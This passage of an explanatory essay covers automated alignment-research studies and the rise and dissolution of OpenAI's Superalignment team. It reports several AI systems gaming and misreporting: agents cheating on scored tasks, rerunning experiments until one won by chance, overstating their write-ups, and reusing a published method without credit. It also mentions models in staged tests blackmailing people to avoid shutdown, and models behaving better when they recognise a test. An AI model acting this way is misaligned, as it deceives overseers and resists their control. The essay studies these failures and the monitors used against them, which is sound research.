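The follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents problems closer to ordinary safety work. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), inventing facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the scores and tried again.

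The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered on three to five public tests:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half its gap. The researchers combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, while one that closed 50% on both would score 50%. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not copy good behavior from a stronger model, and a separate AI monitor read each method's code before it ran.

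The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal) of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

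Unlike the agents, however, the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, but a researcher who saw that result could have adjusted the method and tried again. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues accepted that the comparison wasn't direct, and proposed that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

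The experiment closest to OpenAI's plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had only begun Anthropic's alignment training. Its best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

This result is encouraging, but the two models were very close in ability. On a general index, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. Sonnet 5 also had more than 50 attempts at choosing data to do well in the same simulated conversations that produced the final score. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through a long period of further training on other tasks.

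The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, or 2.4%, and none of these attempts became a reported method. They later retitled the report *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), dropping the word "reliably". They also qualified their claim that the agents preserved general ability, saying instead that the agents "largely" preserved it.

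### Why a score makes research easier

In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents could get an automatic score within hours showing whether an idea had worked. An agent with such a score doesn't need good judgment about which ideas are promising, because it can try many of them. If each idea has a 2% chance of working, 150 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and the score identifies any that succeed. Without a score, somebody has to pick out the three or so good ideas among the 150. Anthropic said it had deliberately chosen a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems are less tidy.

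A score also avoids much of the circularity objection, because reviewers can see that a model now gives fewer deceptive answers on a test without following the agent's reasoning. They still have to decide whether the test measures the right thing, and there may be no test that does for the failures that worry people most in a superintelligence.

Agents can fail even when their work is scored. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. The human researchers' technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

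Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training. At equal running times it achieved only 15%, apparently by borrowing from older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the work's success and originality. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check everything carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

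Two newer models had probably been trained on the human paper and still didn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the technique but abandoned it after several failed experiments.

Compute probably doesn't explain why these agents did so much worse than Anthropic's. In the August study, 150 half-hour training runs would have taken about 75 GPU-hours, a fortieth of what each model had in Epoch AI's test, although the runs in that test may have needed much more compute. A more important difference is that Epoch AI's agents had to improve on a strong existing method with something new, while Anthropic's agents in August started from models with obvious faults, many of which already had a published remedy. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods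 followed one published technique.

Agents have done no better on research that has no simple score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. With six days and thousands of dollars of compute, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. This fits Leike's division of the work. Agents now do much of the first group of tasks, which he expected the industry to automate, but the second group, which his team meant to automate, has proved much harder.

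### The assumptions behind the plan

Burns and colleagues listed six assumptions behind a version of the plan that relies on weak-to-strong generalization. They didn't take these for granted, and wanted researchers to test them or work to make them true.

One claim behind the plan is that developers can align an AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. The August study gives this some support, since agents reduced deception and several other failures without any agreed theory of ethics. But people had chosen what counted as a failure, and privacy and social bias in particular involve disputed values.

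The plan also assumes that future AI systems will naturally learn concepts such as honesty. A system's concept of honesty would have to extend to new situations as people would want if they understood everything the system did, and developers would have to be able to draw it out. The Pythia and OLMo experiments support this assumption for helpfulness and harmlessness, but not for matters that no person understands.

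Unless a small amount of optimization is enough, any concept that developers draw out must also withstand optimization, or a model could learn to exploit the concept's flaws, as the Atari agent did with its reward model. The evidence is mixed. In August, half an hour of training produced improvements that carried over to unfamiliar tests, but in April, agents that spent hundreds of hours pursuing a single score found ways to game it.

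Burns and colleagues further assumed that a base model, one trained only to predict text, would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of its own. It would then have no reason to deceive its developers, who could safely use it to build an aligned system. The cheating by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 doesn't contradict this, because those models had received much more training, but it does show that the assumption can't be relied on after such training. An automated researcher needs further training too, so developers would still have to find out whether that training had made it deceptive.

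The first models able to automate alignment research should also be only moderately superhuman. Burns and colleagues suggested that the gap between supervisor and model would be at most a factor of about 10,000 in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Their experiments included wider gaps, but only between models no better than GPT-4. Anthropic's tests covered much smaller gaps, with a student eight times the size of its teacher in April and two Claude models of nearly equal ability in August.

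A single number may also be a poor measure of the gap. AI systems in 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they struggle to carry out an original research project. By the time a model can do all of alignment research, it may be far better than people at many other things.

The remaining assumption is a gradual takeoff, in which somewhat superhuman models exist for long enough to finish the alignment work before AI systems rapidly improve themselves or cause a catastrophe. Progress so far has been gradual in that models became useful for research long before they could do all of it, but it has also been very fast. The evaluation group METR tracks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives figures of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes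 in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early May 2026.

By June, the measurement had become very imprecise. METR (2026) estimated 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol after discarding attempts in which the model had cheated, but the plausible range was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people used AI to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight. The two models were released only about four months apart.

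Leike had given Filan two reasons to think there would be time. Large training runs take months, so developers could use an AI researcher for a while before its more capable successor was ready. He also thought alignment would gain more from automation than capabilities research, because far fewer people worked on it. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on making AI more capable. If each group gains 10,000 AI researchers, the alignment group grows from a tenth of the capabilities group's size to about nine-tenths. If automation instead makes everyone 100 times as productive, the ratio stays at one to ten. Leike's second reason therefore depends on how much compute a company gives to alignment.

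## The pledge of compute and the end of the team

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged compute for this plan, but people familiar with the team's work later said the company never came close to delivering it.

### What a fifth of the compute meant

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of compute, 20% of what it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", AIwire reported.

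An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, then used 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. If it reserved 20 units a year for alignment, alignment's share would fall from 20% in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth. Over the four years, alignment would use 80 of 4,000 units, or 2% of the total. A fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have been 800 units, ten times as much.

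Reserving 20 units throughout is also the most generous reading of the promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a source who said nobody had set clear rules for calculating the share. The team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Under either of the last two readings, the pledge totals 20 units in the example, a quarter of the total under the first.

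| Year | All compute (invented units) | 20% every year | 5% every year | Mostly in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| **Total** | **4,000** | **80** | **20** | **20** |
| **Share of all compute** | | **2%** | **0.5%** | **0.5%** |

The percentages in the column headings refer to the original 100 units. On every reading, the pledge becomes easier to keep as the company grows. Twenty units are a fifth of the company's compute in the first year but less than a hundredth in the fourth, so a company short of chips would have a strong reason to delay setting them aside.

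The word "secured" was unclear too. It could have meant only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also capacity that a supplier had agreed to provide later. OpenAI didn't give the total in its announcement, so outsiders could not work out what a fifth of it was.

OpenAI also did not promise the compute to the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, including by scaling up and deploying new methods. But it introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence, as parts of one effort, so people who joined the team had good reason to think it would get much of the compute.

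### What the team received

Kahn's article appeared in *Fortune* on May 21, 2024, a few days after the team's end became public. He had spoken to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023.

According to these sources, the team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and received far less than the promised share. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra time on the company's chips for new projects. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply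 to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team had still managed to publish the weak-to-strong experiments, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that it got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both could be right, since an existing shortage can get worse. But if the team was already short of compute in the summer of 2023, the boardroom conflict cannot be the only cause.

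Kahn's sources were anonymous and gave no budget figures, but two team members, Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, made similar complaints under their own names. The anonymous sources told Kahn they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (company shares they had already earned) or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back a former employee's vested equity for criticizing the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this term, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never used it.

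The reports don't prove that OpenAI broke its literal promise, because it had until July 2027 to provide the compute. In the last column of the table, a team with only 2 units in its first year would be on schedule. That schedule would make some sense, since the plan needed most of its compute after an automated researcher existed. But OpenAI apparently never told the team that it was following such a schedule. A researcher who joined in 2023 because of the pledge would have expected to use the compute well before 2027.

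### The vote to remove Sam Altman

In November 2023 Sutskever was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. He voted with other directors to fire Altman, and the board chose him to tell Altman. Much of the staff rebelled. Sutskever soon wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the decision, and within days Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever and several other directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

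Sutskever explained the vote in May 2026, testifying under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and spent about that long gathering evidence for the board. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

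Sutskever told the court that executives can't achieve any grand goal without correct information, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). He criticized his fellow directors for being inexperienced and rushing the process. Helen Toner, then also a director, testified that the board had no single reason for firing Altman, and mentioned concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. In these accounts, the directors acted because they didn't trust Altman, and the compute pledge doesn't come up.

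The failed vote hurt the team. Some reports said Sutskever was still leading it remotely that winter, but Kahn's sources denied this. They said he never came back to work, couldn't see what the team was doing and played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. They also said he was the only person on the team with enough influence in the company to win arguments about compute. Leike therefore had to run the team without him for nearly six months.

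The team still released the weak-to-strong paper in December, less than a month after Altman's return. OpenAI also announced the $10 million grants program that month. The grants may have helped researchers at universities and nonprofits study the problem, but they didn't give OpenAI's own researchers more chips.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI's July 2023 announcement had two authors and named only one other team member, Aschenbrenner, as a contributor. The company fired him in the spring of 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*).

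Aschenbrenner gave a different account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said the supposed leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had checked for sensitive information and sent to three outside researchers for comments. He believed a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had written criticizing OpenAI's security and shared with board members. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. The two sides disagree about whether the document was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason he was fired.

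According to *OpenAI #8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Aschenbrenner described personnel changes and some "reprioritization" after November 2023. He said that the 20% compute commitment had been a key part of recruiting many people and that OpenAI had broken it. Aschenbrenner is not a neutral witness, because OpenAI fired him, but he was in a position to know what recruits had been told, and his account of the compute fits what Kahn's sources said.

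### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving, and Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned." In his farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist. He made no complaints and said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally.

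Leike waited until Friday to explain his resignation, in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. In his best-known line, which *Fortune* quoted the same day, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had demonstrated a new flagship model, GPT-4o, that week.

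Leike wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. A chronology of that week, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, reproduces his list of neglected areas, which included superalignment, security, monitoring, confidentiality, the effects of AI on society, and robustness against people trying to make models misbehave. He thought these problems were hard and worried that OpenAI wasn't on course to solve them.

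Leike's complaint about compute was more specific. He wrote that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research. He didn't mention the 20% pledge in this passage or say how much compute the team had received. That timing fits what the five sources told Kahn, that access got worse after November, but it doesn't rule out an earlier shortage.

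Leike ended by telling OpenAI's remaining employees to "learn to feel the AGI", a slogan for taking the arrival of AGI seriously. He said he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

### The dissolution and the leaders' reply

Bloomberg reported on the same Friday that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into the company's broader research, as Goldman and Kahn noted. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. The team had existed for a little over ten months of its planned four years.

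Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him for his work and wrote that the company needed to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop", world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a move toward testing the models OpenAI was developing and away from theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe.

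Altman and Brockman's approach had merit, because researchers can learn things from an actual model that they could not have worked out in advance. The Superalignment team also preferred experiments to pure theory, but it had chosen its experiments to prepare for models that people could not supervise, and testing each new model before its release doesn't necessarily do that. In the passages Kahn quoted, Altman and Brockman also didn't respond to Leike's complaint about compute.

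### Where the work and the researchers went

OpenAI said that its other research groups would absorb the team's work. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, which relied on a report in *Wired*. He was a natural choice because he had written the August 2022 statement on alignment with Leike and Jeffrey Wu. But he too left the company in August 2024, less than three months after the team ended.

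In late May OpenAI also created a safety and security committee to make recommendations to the company on important safety and security decisions. The committee could advise against releasing a model, for example, but it wasn't a research group that could work out how to supervise a superintelligence. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, nevertheless described it as a new team with the same task as the old one. Board members, including Altman, led the committee, which led to concerns that the company was policing itself.

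Researchers kept leaving through the summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named eight who had gone by late August, besides Sutskever and Leike:

- Collin Burns, who had led the weak-to-strong paper
- Jan Hendrik Kirchner
- Jeffrey Wu
- Jonathan Uesato
- Steven Bills
- Yuri Burda
- Todor Markov
- John Schulman

With Wu and Schulman gone, all three people who wrote the 2022 statement had left OpenAI. Goldman's list included people who had never belonged to the Superalignment team, because she was counting departures among people who worked on AGI safety more generally.

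Her estimate of the total came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April after losing confidence in OpenAI's leaders. He said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, rather than coordinating their departures. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

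These were one critic's rough numbers and his guess at other people's motives. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone who had left. He also said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

### How OpenAI restated the pledge

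In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), asked the company to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, to say what percentage it was using for that research.

The senators made the pledge sound broader than it was. They left out that it applied only to compute secured by July 2023, and they wrote "AI safety" where OpenAI had written "superintelligence alignment".

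Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. According to NDTV's summary of his letter, OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. Kwon specified that the promise concerned compute the company had already secured when it made the promise. He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one particular team. In his answer on this point, he gave no figure for the compute OpenAI had allocated so far.

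Altman restated the commitment more loosely on X the next day, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. He added "as we said last july", but the company had said something different then.

Kwon was right that the original wording didn't reserve the compute for one team, but he and Altman also changed what the compute was for. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised it for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and had described its safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as additional to the new team's work. Under the 2024 wording, the company could apparently count that other work toward the 20%, including testing a new model for dangerous abilities or training it to refuse harmful requests, even if it devoted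 no more compute to supervising systems smarter than people.

Altman's version also appeared larger because he left out the words "secured to date". In the invented example, 20% of all compute in the fourth year would be 540 units, while the original pledge required at most 20. A company that used 540 units for safety of every kind would far exceed the amount it had originally promised, but could still be neglecting the problem it had named. Without figures for OpenAI's total compute and how it was used, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was keeping either promise.

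### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, argued in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Former employees and directors testified under oath at the trial, held in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. In the testimony that news organizations reported, no witness said how much compute the team had received.

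Sutskever testified that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". He also defended the company's need for money, arguing that large computers are impossible without funding. The two statements are consistent. OpenAI needed products and investors to pay for its compute, but the team lost the competition with those products for the same chips.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her time there (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial AI products needed a great deal of compute, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

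According to the same report, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and the Superalignment team. That date can't be right for Superalignment, because several news organizations reported in May 2024 that the team had been dissolved, and OpenAI reassigned its members then. Campbell or the reporter probably confused the timing of the two closures.

The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about Musk's claims against the company and its leaders, so the ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI had kept its promise of compute.

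## What the episode shows about OpenAI's belief in the problem

Whether OpenAI believed in the problem it named in July 2023 is a separate question from whether the problem is real or whether the team's members believed in it. A company can neglect a real danger, and sincere researchers can be wrong. OpenAI's refusals to give the team compute and the resignations of 2024 are evidence about the company's priorities, but not about how a superintelligence would behave.

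### How real the problem looked by 2026

Leike has grown more optimistic since he left OpenAI. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". In 2025 he had been nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic, because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying, cheating on programming tests and, in staged scenarios, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. By January he thought the memo had aged badly.

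His main evidence came from automated audits. One AI system receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and another grades the transcript. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better on these audits than its models from May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best of them. Models sometimes behave better because they recognize a test, but Leike thought this explained little of the improvement. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made one model prone to recognizing tests, the model also became less misaligned.

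Leike called all of this alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models do. He wrote that supervising work people can't follow is still an unsolved problem. His team had spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard tasks with no clear standard of success, but had made little progress and didn't really know why. The improvement he described was in behavior that people can recognize, while OpenAI's 2023 argument was about what happens once they can't.

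Leike still relied on the 2023 plan and thought the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts, and since Sonnet 3.7 it could pass the team's own interview on research ideas. Leike accepted that judging which ideas are worth pursuing might be hard to automate, but said such decisions took up very little of his team's time. But time is a poor measure of their importance, because a decision made in an hour can determine whether a month of experiments produces meaningful results.

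Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, was gloomier. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most current language models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post from that March, similarly argued that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but too slowly to match the rising stakes.

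The disagreement is mostly about how much people can infer about future systems from present success. Almost nobody involved thinks the problem of 2023 has gone away. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. If the risk depends that much on effort, a company's decisions about compute matter a lot, even though they are not evidence that the problem exists.

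### What the team's leaders did next

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. His team there continues most of the Superalignment agenda, including work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and how to align an automated alignment researcher.

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and said that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. That requires building a superintelligence as well as aligning it. Founding the company is clear evidence that he thought superintelligence was achievable, but weaker evidence of how hard he thought alignment would be.

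*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) pointed out that both men could have had prestigious, well-paid jobs making AI more capable, at OpenAI or elsewhere. Leike also gave up access to what was then the leading company's models when he left. A skeptic could answer that he was already famous for alignment research and that Anthropic wanted to hire such people. But he has spent years at two companies on the same unsolved problem and has published his failures as well as his successes. It is hard to see why he would do this if he thought the problem was imaginary.

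### Why spending and authority count for more than statements

A company doesn't have beliefs as a person does, because its executives, directors and researchers may disagree, and a new chief scientist may think differently from the last one. For practical purposes, OpenAI believed in the problem to the extent that it acted on concern about it when that meant giving up other things it wanted.

OpenAI's statements are weak evidence that it believed in the problem, because statements are easy to make and can be useful for other reasons. The 2023 announcement, for example, was also a recruitment notice. Committing compute is better evidence because a chip running an alignment experiment can't serve ChatGPT's customers. Authority matters for a similar reason, since a safety group that can delay a profitable release has some power over the company. If the group can only give advice, it depends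 on managers who may have other priorities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies that believed in the problem would announce a project like Superalignment, as would 60% of companies that didn't. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI believed in it should then raise that estimate to only 60% after the announcement. Suppose also that, among companies that announced such a project, half of the believers and 5% of the others would deliver the promised compute. Delivery would then raise the estimate to 94%, while failure to deliver would lower it to 44%.

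OpenAI's failure to deliver changes the figure much less than delivery would have, because sincere companies also often break expensive promises. The failure is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether it thought the danger was real.

Outsiders in 2023 could judge OpenAI's commitment only by its promise of compute, which the team had not yet received. *AISN 14*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter from that July, treated the team as the largest commitment to alignment that any leading AI laboratory or government had made. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", although he was deeply skeptical of the plan.

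Actual spending can also mislead, because some alignment research improves products. RLHF made chatbots pleasant to use, so a company with no interest in superintelligence would still have paid for it. The most informative spending is on work that has no prospect of improving the next product, and much of the Superalignment team's work was of this kind.

### Five explanations for the team's end

There are at least five explanations for what happened to the team, and they lead to different expectations.

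| Explanation | Expected before May 2024 | Expected afterward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI never believed in the problem | Publicity, with few resources behind it | The subject fades once it stops being useful |
| OpenAI believed in it but put products first | The team's requests lose to more urgent uses of compute | Warnings continue, but OpenAI rarely makes large sacrifices until a danger is immediate |
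| A leadership conflict destroyed the team | Good support until November 2023 | Support returns under leaders whom Altman trusts |
| OpenAI merged the work into other groups | A planned handover | The same research continues, with clear leaders and enough compute |
| OpenAI changed its technical approach | Compute moves to a different alignment method | Researchers pursue the same goal by the new method |

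Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, a leadership conflict could remove the team's protector and leave the team exposed to managers who preferred to use the compute for products.

Eight days after Sutskever announced his resignation, Salib argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that OpenAI had put products first. He reached this explanation by eliminating others. If OpenAI had solved alignment, or had found that it could never build a dangerous system, the team would have been obsolete, but its leaders could have moved to other work at the company instead of leaving. Opinions inside OpenAI might have shifted, but Salib thought it would still be irresponsible to disband the team after ten months while the company's chief scientist remained worried.

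Salib also rejected the idea that the warnings had always been marketing. Companies that sell dangerous products, such as cigarettes or opioids, have usually hidden the danger, and telling customers that a product might kill them is a strange way to attract them. He concluded that OpenAI had begun to act like a normal company as it gained users, its valuation rose and regulation came closer.

This is a good argument against pure marketing, but it isn't decisive. A company that warns about superintelligence also signals to investors and recruits that it expects to build something extraordinarily powerful. Salib did not discuss whether the work might continue in other groups. He also thought safety researchers would leave the best-equipped laboratory only if it had abandoned safety, but Leike had a good alternative at Anthropic, and Sutskever had just lost a struggle with the chief executive.

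The leadership conflict explains the timing well, since most of *Fortune*'s sources said the compute shortage worsened after the vote against Altman. It doesn't explain why the team depended so heavily on one cofounder to win arguments about compute the company had already promised, or why one source remembered a shortage from the start.

### OpenAI's case for merging the work

In May 2024 OpenAI said that integrating the team's researchers more deeply across the company would help it achieve its safety goals. OpenAI had expected from the start that many teams would contribute, so it did not invent this idea to cover the resignations.

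OpenAI has also continued to work on the subject. It publishes the *Alignment Research Blog*, and its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* describes a team that studies whether people can read models' reasoning well enough to support scalable oversight. According to the advertisement, OpenAI uses the resulting monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs. Because these monitors have a practical use, a product company can justify funding them more easily than a study of how GPT-4 learns from a much smaller model.

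The handover was a poor example of a planned merger, though, because it came in the week both leaders resigned, and Schulman and several of the team's best-known researchers soon left too. OpenAI lost many of the people who knew the work, so the merger didn't amount to continuing it, even if others later took up similar questions.

Changes to other safety groups are harder to interpret. In late 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In early 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, which explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Neither group did technical research on supervising superhuman systems, so their closures aren't evidence of what happened to that research. But they suggest that separate groups with a long-term purpose were vulnerable to closure at OpenAI even when nobody was trying to remove the chief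 executive.

OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded a third group, the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had done so at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

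The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Both describe separate people in charge of separate risks, and the dispute is largely about whether this still counts as one team. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin's original concern was that no single team would see the whole picture any longer. Jain's role partly addresses that concern, and how well it does so depends on Jain's staff, compute and influence over releases.

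### Pachocki's essay of September 2026

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024, published the fullest later account of the problem by a senior OpenAI executive, *An Alien Mind* (2026). He called alignment "the core problem in AI research" and wrote that no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

He began by recalling a night in mid-2023, around the time of the Superalignment announcement. A project called RLSlow had just produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. He was recalling this three years later and had a reason to present OpenAI as thoughtful. But if his account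 is accurate, at least one person who would soon run the company's research took superintelligence very seriously in private.

Pachocki divided alignment into two parts. Goal alignment means that a system tries to do what it was asked to do, including working out what the person meant. Value alignment means that it holds to broad principles, such as honesty, even when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. He considered value alignment more important in the long run, and generalization its fundamental challenge. As models become smarter, they face situations increasingly unlike those in training, and developers can't be sure that the values they rewarded will carry over. Those values also have to hold whether or not a model believes that people are watching.

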